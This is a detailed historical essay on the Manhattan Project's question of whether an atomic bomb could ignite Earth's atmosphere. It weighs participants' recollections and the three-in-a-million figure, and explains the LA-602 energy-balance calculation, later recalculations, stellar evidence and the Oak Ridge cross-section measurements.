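# Would the Bomb Ignite the Atmosphere? The Manhattan Project's Calculation and Its Use in Arguments About Risk

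## The question raised in 1942 and how the participants remembered it

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley, California, whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the Earth. The group, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was working out the theory of the bomb for what became the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Another member, Hans Bethe, checked the idea and thought it extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski studied it further at Los Alamos. On 16 July 1945 the laboratory exploded its first bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

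Writers on catastrophic risk, recently including risk from artificial intelligence, cite the episode as an early case in which scientists had to work out whether their own experiment might end human life. Much of what they cite comes from participants who spoke ten to fifty years later. A novelist published the most famous detail, a probability of three in a million.

### Fission, fusion and the condition for ignition

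The Trinity bomb worked by fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Air contains no such fuel, so this reaction cannot spread beyond the bomb.

Teller's worry concerned fusion, the joining or rearranging of two light nuclei in a collision. (Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, trace the word to 1950, and the wartime physicists said "thermonuclear".) Most of the air is nitrogen, and two colliding nitrogen nuclei can form carbon and oxygen, or magnesium and helium. The second reaction releases up to 17.7 MeV, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei; the fission of one uranium nucleus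 releases about 170 MeV. The air therefore holds a great deal of nuclear energy, but releasing it is difficult.

The obstacle is the Coulomb barrier, the electrical repulsion between positively charged nuclei. A nitrogen nucleus has seven units of charge, so two of them repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. To react, they must either collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion or tunnel through the barrier, a quantum effect that becomes rapidly rarer as the collision energy falls. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, credits George Gamow with the basic 1928 formula for tunnelling. Physicists express the likelihood of a reaction as a cross section, the effective target area that one particle presents to another, and measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres).

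Heat causes the hard collisions. The temperatures in question are so high that physicists state them as an energy per particle, with 1 MeV corresponding to about 11.6 billion kelvin. The temperature at the centre of the Sun, about 15 million kelvin, is only about 0.0013 MeV.

A bomb might well make some nitrogen nuclei react without igniting the atmosphere. Ignition requires the reactions in each newly heated region of air to produce energy faster than the region loses it. Hot air loses energy chiefly through bremsstrahlung, the radiation electrons emit when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes. If losses exceed gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air. If gains exceed losses at some temperature, ignition still requires a bomb that can heat enough air to that temperature.

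### From Berkeley to Trinity

The fear grew out of a plan for a larger weapon. In the autumn of 1941, Enrico Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. Teller at first decided that it would not work. In 1942 he went back over his objections with Konopinski. Invention & Technology's *What Edward Teller Did* quotes a recollection that the two cleared the obstacles one by one until they believed an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium. Teller presented the idea to the Berkeley group, and it led to the question of whether a bomb could also ignite the air.

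Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview with a journalist, who later published it in full (Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller came into the office and asked about nitrogen. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory and then his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe examined whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller quickly agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned. Bethe added that in 1942 the group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, and only later learned how hard it is. This helps explain their alarm about the air, which arose during a few weeks when fusion in general looked easier than it was.

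Compton was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. He met Oppenheimer's train and drove him to the water, where they could talk in private. Wiescher suggests that Oppenheimer went to Compton for his expertise as well as his rank. Compton was a leading expert on how electrons and radiation exchange energy, and the cooling of the fireball depended on that exchange.

Oppenheimer's trip to see Compton took place in the summer of 1942, though some sources date it a year later. Wiescher and Langanke give the 1942 date, with Berkeley as the starting point, and Bethe also placed the episode in that year. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943, with Los Alamos as the starting point. Washington University's *Oppenheimer* also gives July 1943 and cites a 1959 magazine article, which is probably where the later date comes from. But by July 1943 Oppenheimer was running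 Los Alamos and reported to General Leslie Groves, not Compton. The best evidence for the earlier date is a letter, reproduced by Chadwick and Reed, that Compton wrote on 18 September 1942 to James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's overseers. In it Compton discussed the hydrogen bomb, which he called "Oppenheimer's new result", so he cannot have first heard of it at the lake ten months later.

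That letter is also one of the few relevant papers that survive from before Trinity. Chadwick and Reed think its awestruck tone "likely" reflects the talk about the atmosphere, which is only a reasonable guess. Oppenheimer's summary of the Berkeley meeting, a memorandum of 20 August 1942, remains classified. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on ignition in 1943, but only references to it have been found.

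The report usually quoted on this question, LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. It is not a record of what the physicists knew in July 1945, though popular accounts sometimes present it as the calculation that allowed the test to go ahead. Its reasoning may well resemble the wartime reasoning, since Konopinski contributed to both.

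By the morning of the test, the subject had become a joke, at least for some. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire; in another version, the bet was on whether it would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension, and that a few people may have taken the bet. Conant had expected a quick flash. When the white light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds, his immediate thought was that the reaction in the atmosphere, which people near him had joked about minutes before, had really happened. His fright shows that the possibility was still in his mind, but not that he had assigned it any probability beforehand. Bethe, who had helped to design the initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons, worried that the bomb would fizzle. He told Horgan that the other outcome,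 ignition of the atmosphere, never occurred to him.

### Seven statements by three participants

Apart from the jokes and Conant's fright, the story rests mainly on what Teller, Compton and Bethe said later.

| Date | Years after 1942 | Witness | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | 3 | Teller, in a letter to Fermi | A hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air; the risk had been greater at Trinity |
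| 1955 | 13 | Teller, in the journal *Science* | Konopinski proved that a hydrogen bomb could ignite neither the air nor the ocean |
| 1956 | 14 | Compton, in his memoir *Atomic Quest* | Oppenheimer brought the fear to the lake, and the two agreed that it needed further work |
| 1959 | 17 | Compton, as the novelist Pearl Buck reported him | He would have stopped the project above a chance of about three in a million |
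| 1976 | 34 | Bethe, in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | There was never any possibility of ignition |
| 1982 | 40 | Bethe, in an interview | He had not believed in it "from the first minute" |
| 1991 | 49 | Bethe, in an interview | Ignition looked incredibly unlikely in 1942, and Konopinski later showed it to be impossible |

Teller's 1945 letter is by far the earliest account, and it is hard to reconcile with Bethe's certainty. Teller told Fermi that the conclusions before Trinity had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He had a reason to say this, since he was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and wanted to present its risks as better understood. Still, he was writing fifteen weeks after the test to a man who had been there and could have contradicted him. In his 1955 account, quoted in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller expressed no doubt, writing that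 Konopinski "did prove" the point soon after the laboratory opened in 1943.

Compton's testimony is strong evidence of the alarm but weak evidence of how it ended. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, so the matter went on "spooking in his mind". Compton's memory of the meeting at the lake is also a little confused. Nautilus points out that he told the story as if Oppenheimer had come to announce the discovery of fusion, which physicists had known about for years. The new idea was to use it in a bomb.

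Bethe was the best placed of the three to judge the physics, and he gave his account last. His memory for dates was fallible. He told Horgan that Compton had given his interview in about 1947 or 1948, which was some eleven years too early. In the 1991 transcript, he used "unlikely" for his own check in 1942 and "impossible" only for Konopinski's later work. This difference tends to get lost in retellings. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, for example, applies the stronger wording to the calculations that followed Oppenheimer's alarm in 1942. Wiescher and Langanke are closer to the transcript when they write that Bethe estimated the probability as very low. They add that, without measured cross sections, nobody could yet call ignition impossible.

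A German story from the same year also depends on a memoir. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in 1970 that he had asked Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction, once begun, might continue without limit, and that Heisenberg had given him no final answer. Speer added that the prospect did not please Hitler. Some writers have inferred that this fear stopped the German bomb project. Nautilus rejects the inference because the German physicists doubted that they could deliver a weapon in time to affect the war.

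### Compton's three in a million

Buck's article, "The Bomb—The End of the World?", published in March 1959 in the Sunday newspaper supplement *The American Weekly*, made the story public and is the source of the three-in-one-million figure. In the first of the two sentences that Inside Science reproduces, Buck reports Compton as saying that he would not proceed if the chances that the explosion would vaporize the Earth proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". This was the limit of the risk he would accept. In the second, she states the outcome in her own voice, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", but doesn't give the figures or say who produced them.

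Later writers confused the threshold with the calculated probability and then changed the number. Horace C. Dudley, who revived the story in 1975, treated "slightly less than three parts in a million" as the probability the scientists had found and omitted the threshold. In the note at the end of the Bethe interview, Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. He repeats the figure in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). Three in a million is one in 333,000, so the error makes the danger appear nine times smaller. Horgan's note also credits Compton with the calculation, although Bethe complains in the interview just above it that Compton never saw one.

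It is doubtful that anyone could have calculated such a probability. Compton could choose three in a million as the most he would tolerate, because setting a threshold takes no physics. The physicists, however, were comparing the rates of energy gain and energy loss, which gives a ratio rather than a probability. For a given bomb and given cross sections, the air either ignites or does not, so the outcome was not a matter of chance like a throw of dice. To get from the ratio to a probability, someone would have had to estimate how likely it was that nitrogen reacted far more readily than the theory assumed, and how likely it was that the theory had left something out. Wiescher and Langanke note that there were no experimental data on the relevant cross sections before Trinity, so the first estimate would have been a guess, and there was no method for making the second.

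A physicist might still have offered a very small number as a measure of personal confidence, and Compton might have remembered it, but such a guess would be unlikely to fall "slightly" below a limit set in advance. LA-602 contains no probability either. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. *Nautilus* questions how much of the interview even took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat *Atomic Quest* almost word for word.

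### Dudley's article and Bethe's reply

Buck published the three-in-a-million figure in 1959, but readers could not check it for years because LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s (sources give both 1973 and 1979 for its release). In November 1975 Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans. He took the figure from Buck and described an accidental chain reaction that would consume the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. He wanted someone to rerun the calculations on a modern computer.

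Bethe answered in the same magazine in 1976. He wrote that there had never been a probability of slightly less than three in a million. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for opposing it. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Department of Energy in a classified letter that extremely conservative calculations ruled out a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea, even for bombs of unrealistically high yield.

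Dudley accepted some of the criticism and shifted his argument to the hydrogen in sea water. The magazine's editor ended the correspondence by pointing out that ordinary hydrogen, unlike deuterium, needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun. The critics' case was much stronger on the physics. However, Bethe's sentence about probabilities describes what he knew in 1976 and does not establish how sure a careful person could have been in July 1945.

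In a comment that Horgan appended to the 2023 article, the historian Alex Wellerstein wrote that he suspects Bethe was sick of the subject after the Dudley affair and played down both the effort that had gone into it and the concern that lingered in 1945. That seems plausible and fits Teller's letter to Fermi. The recollections are good evidence for the outline of events, because men with different interests told the same story: Teller raised the question, Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to travel halfway across the continent, and Bethe and then Konopinski worked on it. But they are poor evidence for how confident anyone felt before the test, since all of them date from after the bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere. The three-in-a-million figure comes from a single witness, who was reporting a conversation held long after the war with a man who, if Bethe was right, had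 never seen the calculations.

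## The calculation in report LA-602

In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning that the recollections leave out. They compared the energy hot air would gain and lose at each temperature, then calculated how large a bomb would be needed to heat enough air to the dangerous temperatures, and what would happen to a reaction if one somehow began.

Because the nitrogen cross section had not been measured, LA-602 adopted a policy "of exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable", using values that made ignition more likely wherever it had to guess. If the air does not ignite even under these assumptions, correcting most errors in them would only make it look safer. The policy does not protect against a process that nobody thought to include.

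### The energy gain

Oxygen and argon nuclei are more tightly bound than nitrogen nuclei and would yield comparatively little energy, so LA-602 treats reactions between two nitrogen nuclei as the main danger. Two nitrogen nuclei would release the most energy by merging completely into silicon, but such mergers are rare, and they give off their energy as gamma rays, which would escape without heating the air. Usually the two nuclei rearrange themselves and eject a smaller particle. The most energetic rearrangement produces magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. LA-602 assumes that every reaction releases this much, although many would release less. The reaction that produces carbon and oxygen, for example, releases about 10.5 MeV.

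They also made a pessimistic assumption about the cross section. They supposed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a cross section equal to the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns. In one version of the calculation they used this value at all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other, which greatly overstates the cross section for slow nuclei. In the other version they allowed for the Coulomb barrier, which for two nitrogen nuclei is a little under 9 MeV high. They kept the value of 2 barns above that energy and reduced it below that energy according to Gamow's formula for tunnelling. Wiescher calls the estimate crude but "most likely" a reliable upper limit, and later measurements supported him.

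The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus in the heated air, is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4×10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, and v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds present at a given temperature. The factor of ½ appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Gamow and Teller first used this kind of average in 1938 to calculate how fast stars burn.

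At a temperature of 10 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres per second on average. With a cross section of 2 barns, a typical nucleus would react within about seven millionths of a second, and these reactions would release about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

LA-602 also considers protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen. Dry air contains very few, but an explosion over the sea could raise large clouds of steam. Only two reactions between protons and nitrogen release enough energy to matter. One needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a per cent of natural nitrogen. The other releases less than half of the 17.7 MeV already assumed, and a proton is a smaller target for a nitrogen nucleus than another nitrogen nucleus is. Steam would therefore add little to the gain, which the report already exaggerates.

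Secondary reactions were a subtler possibility. The protons, neutrons and alpha particles from one reaction start out fast and might strike other nitrogen nuclei before they slow down. Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and found that it reacted appreciably only at certain widely spaced energies. Even at those energies, the cross section was about an eighth of a barn, one-sixteenth of the figure assumed for reactions between two nitrogen nuclei, so LA-602 sets these reactions aside as well.

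### The energy loss

A reaction's products share their energy through collisions. A moving particle transfers energy most efficiently to one of similar mass, so the nuclei in the heated air reach a common temperature first. Electrons, which are thousands of times lighter, warm more slowly and lose energy as bremsstrahlung, radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Their temperature settles at the point where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.

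LA-602 therefore uses two temperatures. It fixes the temperature of the nuclei, solves for the temperature of the electrons, and calculates the bremsstrahlung from that. With nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons would be at only a fraction of 1 MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less, so assuming that they were as hot as the nuclei would have greatly overstated the energy loss and given false reassurance.

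LA-602 briefly answers the objection that a large enough fireball might trap its own radiation. The Trinity fireball did so for a time. Wiescher and Langanke note that it was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion and held its heat in. But trapped radiation has to be heated along with the air, and at high temperatures this takes an enormous amount of energy. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air reacted and none of the energy escaped, the release would be about 3.5×10²⁰ MeV. Shared with radiation at the same temperature, that energy would bring the air to only about 0.0014 MeV, roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei have almost no chance of penetrating each other's barrier. A fireball hot enough to be dangerous would therefore have to let its radiation out, and its reactions would have to release energy faster than the radiation carried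 it away.

### The safety factor of 1.6

LA-602 defines the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. When the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it. Both rates rise in proportion to the density of the air, so as long as the radiation escapes, density cancels out and the factor depends on temperature.

When the calculation allows for the Coulomb barrier, the safety factor is very large at low temperatures because hardly any nuclei react. It falls as the temperature rises and more collisions clear the barrier. Near 10 MeV most collisions clear it, so the barrier offers little protection and the two versions of the calculation give similar results. The abstract of LA-602 calls this fall "disquieting" and gives the safety factor as about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, the lowest value in the report. At that value, the air would lose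 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gained.

This margin is smaller than one would like for a question of this kind. The energy gain is proportional to the cross section, so for the gain to equal the radiation loss, nitrogen nuclei would need a cross section of about 3.2 barns instead of the assumed 2, with every reaction still releasing the full 17.7 MeV. But 2 barns already meant that any two nuclei that touched would react. Alternatively, the true radiation loss would have to be more than a third smaller than calculated. Neither looks likely, though LA-602 calls a better measurement of the cross section desirable.

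The safety factor of 1.6 compares energy gain and loss in air that is already at 10 MeV, or about 116 billion kelvin. Nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that temperature. The factor is not a margin in the size of the bomb, so it does not imply that an explosion 1.6 times as powerful as Trinity might have ignited the air.

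### How large a bomb it would take

A heated region of air could ignite the atmosphere only if it were wide enough to stop most of the particles produced by its reactions. If only a thimbleful of air were heated to 10 MeV, the particles would fly out and deposit their energy in the cold air outside.

When two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and an alpha particle, the alpha particle carries off about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released because it is much lighter than the magnesium nucleus. LA-602 estimates that it would travel 57 metres in the heated air. In cold air it would stop within a fraction of a metre, but very hot electrons are much less effective at slowing it down. The report therefore takes a sphere with a radius of 57 metres as the smallest region a bomb would have to heat to ignite the atmosphere.

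A sphere of that size has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains about 3×10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, one and a half times the temperature, so heating them all takes about 4.5×10³² MeV. Heating the electrons as well raises the total to 5×10³² MeV or more, equivalent to about 19,000 megatons of TNT.

Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5×10²⁶ MeV. A bomb would therefore have to fission about a million kilograms and deliver all of the energy to this one sphere of air. In a fission bomb, most of the energy turns into radiation inside the bomb, and the authors thought that at most 1% might go into producing the temperature they feared. That raises the requirement to about 100 million kilograms. Trinity, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, fissioned about one kilogram.

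So the margin in bomb size was between a million and a hundred million. The abstract gives it as a bomb volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. A hundred million kilograms of uranium would fill about 5,000 cubic metres and a million kilograms about 50, so the abstract's figure evidently includes the wasted 99%.

LA-602 identifies two weak points in the size argument. The first is that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy. Deuterium nuclei carry a single unit of charge and make electrons radiate much less than uranium nuclei do, so less of the energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb, and the allowance of 1% might not apply. The second is the reaction that produces carbon and oxygen. These nuclei are heavier and more highly charged than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres, about 540 times smaller in volume,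 might be enough. The second column below gives the results of the same arithmetic for this sphere, and its safety factor is 1.6 scaled by the smaller energy per reaction.

| | Reactions producing magnesium and an alpha particle | Reactions producing carbon and oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per reaction | 17.7 MeV | about 10.5 MeV |
| Safety factor near 10 MeV | about 1.6 | about 2.7 |
| Radius of air to be heated | 57 metres | 7 metres |
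| Energy needed | 5×10³² MeV | 9×10²⁹ MeV |
| Mass fissioned if all the energy heats the air | 1,000 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Mass fissioned if 1% heats the air | 100,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The second column is still very reassuring for Trinity, since two tonnes is about 2,000 times what the bomb fissioned. It is less reassuring for hydrogen bombs, because the energy needed is about 35 megatons, less than the yield of the largest one ever tested. A real bomb of that yield would not heat the sphere to 10 MeV, because the air inside weighs under two tonnes and the bomb would also have to heat its own much greater mass. But this argument is less conclusive than a margin of a factor of a million. For very large hydrogen bombs, the safety of the air depended mainly on the balance of energy gain and loss.

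### The inverse Compton effect

The sphere has to be large to keep the particles in, but a large sphere loses energy in another way. In the Compton effect, a photon, or particle of light, hits an electron at rest and loses energy as the electron recoils. When the electron is already moving very fast, the photon usually gains energy instead and carries it away. In the hot air, this inverse Compton effect would cool the electrons, which would then draw more heat from the nuclei.

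The effect hardly matters in a small fireball, because the photons escape before they hit anything. In fully ionised air at normal density, a photon travels some tens of metres before it hits an electron. A typical photon would therefore collide about once on its way out of a sphere 57 metres in radius, and several times in a larger sphere.

LA-602 also considers a reaction that had already started to spread. It would form an expanding shell, which would eventually resemble a flat wall of burning air moving outwards. As the layer of hot air thickened, photons would take longer to diffuse out of it, and they would take energy from electrons all the way. LA-602 estimates that this energy loss would become important once the wave had travelled about a hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere, and that the reaction would then go out.

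LA-602 omits several other effects that would have reduced the energy available to the reaction, because it uses the most dangerous assumption wherever there was uncertainty.

### "Impossible" and the caveats

The abstract of LA-602 begins by stating that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions "is likely to be started" and ends by calling a chain reaction in air "impossible". Both passages appear in the extract that Inside Science prints. LA-602 uses the word "impossible" after assuming a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres and including the inverse Compton effect. The word applies to the process LA-602 had analysed, in which nitrogen reacts with nitrogen and the burning spreads in a simple wave.

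The last page of LA-602 is more guarded. It says that there remains "the distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could maintain itself in the atmosphere. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. LA-602 concludes that its arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to propagate, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely. But it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks satisfactory experimental foundations.

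The warning about a limited reaction deserves more attention than it usually gets. If all the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb reacted, it would release about 1.5 million megatons. Nothing in LA-602 suggests that a bomb of 1945 or 1946 could have started such a reaction, and the size argument counts against it as it does against ignition of the whole atmosphere. But the inverse Compton effect, which supports the word "impossible" in the report's abstract, would only have limited such a disaster, not prevented it.

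The caveat about other modes of burning is harder to weigh because it concerns possibilities not covered in LA-602. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report omits one reaction, in which the bomb's own neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up the neutron, so it could not have spread. But weapons tests made enough carbon-14 to double its share in the atmosphere by the 1960s. The omission did not affect the risk of ignition, but it shows that a careful group could overlook a reaction that takes place in every nuclear explosion in the air. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that during the early tests "people just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though in hindsight they were "pretty good".

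The Manhattan District History, the Army's internal record of the project, repeats essentially the same results but describes the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere as "assured by science and common sense". That was a fair summary for the nitrogen reaction, but it leaves out the request for further work made by the people who had done the calculation.

### The recalculation of 1979

Some of that further work appeared in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, working at the Livermore laboratory, published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* in *Physical Review A*. Dudley's article, published four years earlier, may well have prompted the study. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so this was hardly a review by outsiders, but it came out in an ordinary physics journal where anyone could check it.

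LA-602 took the most feared reactions and showed that they would die out. Weaver and Wood instead asked what conditions any nuclear detonation must meet to travel an arbitrarily great distance through a flat layer of gas or liquid, such as a planet's atmosphere or ocean. If the air fails to meet a necessary condition, there is no need to consider each way it might burn. This partly answers the worry about a "less simple mode of burning", although the argument still depends on a complete list of reactions and losses.

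Weaver and Wood distinguished two classes of detonation. In one, the radiation is about as hot as the matter it passes through, as in a fireball that traps its own light. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in the transparent air considered in LA-602. They also calculated how much could be contributed by fusion chain reactions, in which the fast products of one reaction set off the next. LA-602 gives only a rough estimate of these reactions. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a propagating nuclear detonation "under any circumstances".

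Weaver and Wood's larger addition was their result for the oceans, because LA-602 deals with water only as steam in the air. Sea water is about a thousand times denser than air, and it contains deuterium, the fuel Teller had originally wanted to burn. But only about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. Weaver and Wood calculated that an ocean could burn if the proportion were one in 300, twenty times the real figure. Even then, igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, equal to about a billion Trinity bombs.

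## Evidence from stars, the laboratory and later bombs

Weaver and Wood's result, like LA-602, was a calculation and could have left something out. Observations of stars, accelerator experiments and later explosions offer a partly independent check.

### Bethe's argument from the stars

Bethe (1946) presented the stellar evidence to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 March, five months before the date on LA-602. The US Navy was then preparing to explode atomic bombs among ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and people were asking whether a bomb could ignite the air or the sea.

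Bethe began with how hot a bomb makes its surroundings. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, such as the firing mechanism, which keeps the temperature outside far below that of the nuclear fuel. He put the surrounding air or water at about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Later figures are a few million degrees for the air and about 15 million for the Sun, so the difference is smaller but the air is still cooler.

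Even at the centre of a star, the reactions are extremely slow. Protons would take several million years, or about 10¹⁴ seconds, to use up the carbon in the Sun, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow to count as an explosion. The reaction between two protons would take several billion years to consume a star's hydrogen, so it is at least 10¹⁷ times too slow, and it would be slower still at 1 million degrees. Air and water also lack the right mixture for the more likely reactions, since air contains nitrogen but little hydrogen, and water contains hydrogen but little nitrogen or carbon.

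Several scientists had written to Bethe to ask how stars could keep burning if air and water could not. His answer was that a star holds its heat. The temperature in the Sun falls so gradually from the centre to the surface that radiation leaks out very slowly, over millions of years according to Wiescher and Langanke. A feeble source of energy is then enough to keep the centre hot. Kilogram for kilogram, the Sun produces far less heat than a human body. A bomb under water, by contrast, could heat only a small volume, and radiation would quickly carry the energy into the cold water around it. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees even the likeliest of these reactions would fall short of replacing the loss by a factor of at least 10²⁶. (The magazine's online reprint of 2020 misprints this number as "1,026", which makes an enormous margin look like a factor of a thousand.)

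The stars also provide evidence against processes that nobody had thought of, which LA-602 could not rule out. Stars contain all the common elements of air and water. If the nuclei of these elements reacted readily by any process at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly.

But the check only covers temperatures up to 20 million degrees, or about 0.0017 MeV. The safety factor in LA-602 is lowest near 10 MeV, a temperature almost 6,000 times higher. Ordinary stars provide no evidence about air at that temperature, so the argument is reassuring only if a bomb cannot heat the air far beyond stellar temperatures.

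Bethe himself pointed out another weakness, which was that nobody had measured the temperature inside a star and the accepted figures came from theory. He therefore wanted readers to treat the stars only as "supplementary evidence" for the calculations. He was right to be cautious, because the theory of stars soon changed. In 1946 he thought that reactions between protons and carbon or nitrogen were slightly more important in normal stars than reactions between two protons. After the war, as Wiescher and Langanke recount, he and his student Edwin Salpeter showed that the Sun gets most of its energy from the proton-proton reactions, though a correction of that size makes no difference to a margin of 10²⁶.

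He based his main argument on the theory of tunnelling, and he denied that this stretched existing knowledge too far. The collisions had less energy than the ones physicists normally studied in the laboratory, and the theory had worked in every test on light nuclei at low energies. The greatest danger he saw was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually easily. Even after allowing for the strongest possible resonance, he found the reactions too weak by many powers of ten.

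Teller had told Fermi five months earlier that the conclusions reached before Trinity rested on long extrapolations. The two views conflict less than they seem to if Teller was thinking of the much higher temperatures that LA-602 considers, where nobody had measured how nitrogen reacts with nitrogen.

The article also reports that in 1946, thirty years before he called ignition "simply impossible", Bethe described the public's concern as "very well taken". He was confident that existing bombs were safe and thought future ones probably would be too, but he considered a fresh analysis "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved design.

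### The Oak Ridge cyclotron

LA-602 had asked for better data on the nitrogen cross section, and the hydrogen bomb made the request more pressing. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the weapon. That August, Alexander Zucker, a physicist who had just finished a doctorate, joined the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. An account published by Y-12 describes the experiment that followed.

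To measure the reaction, Zucker had to fire nitrogen nuclei at other nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to overcome the Coulomb barrier. A cyclotron can do this by circling charged particles in a magnetic field and pushing them on each turn, so that they spiral outwards to the edge. In a given field, the final energy rises with the square of the particle's charge and the square of the machine's radius, so a nitrogen atom that has lost three electrons gains nine times as much energy as one that has lost one. Zucker and a colleague, Royce Jones, had a working source of triply charged nitrogen by November 1950.

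Oak Ridge had a 22-inch cyclotron, which sat in a gap between the magnets of the wartime uranium separators. In the spring of 1951 Zucker began work on a 63-inch version on the same plan. At the same field strength, the greater width would raise the particles' energy about eightfold. Designing, building and installing it took about nine months. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and concluded that it was too small to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat.

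Y-12 gives no date for the measurement, but the building schedule suggests 1952. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November that year, so the physicists probably had their answer before the test, although they didn't publish until 1953. It is less clear whether Zucker knew the measurement's purpose. According to Y-12, he was working on the ignition question from the start, but Wiescher and Langanke report his own recollection that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the data were for. His recollection seems the better evidence, though he may well have guessed.

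The published work was more modest than in the story. In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) bombarded a range of light elements with nitrogen ions at energies up to 30 MeV. When a moving nucleus hits a stationary one of equal mass, only half of its energy is available for the reaction, so such collisions reached about 15 MeV. This was well above the barrier of nearly 9 MeV and equals the average collision energy in air at a temperature of 10 MeV.

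After exposing each target for between one and thirty minutes, they put it under a Geiger counter and identified the products by how quickly the radioactivity faded. This gave them the relative amounts of the products, but no absolute cross sections. Their nitrogen target was tantalum nitride, which turned out to be contaminated with carbon and oxygen. The method also could not detect the two reactions that LA-602 treats as most important for ignition. One leaves magnesium-24 and helium, and the other leaves carbon-12 and oxygen-16. All of these nuclei are stable, so a Geiger counter cannot detect them.

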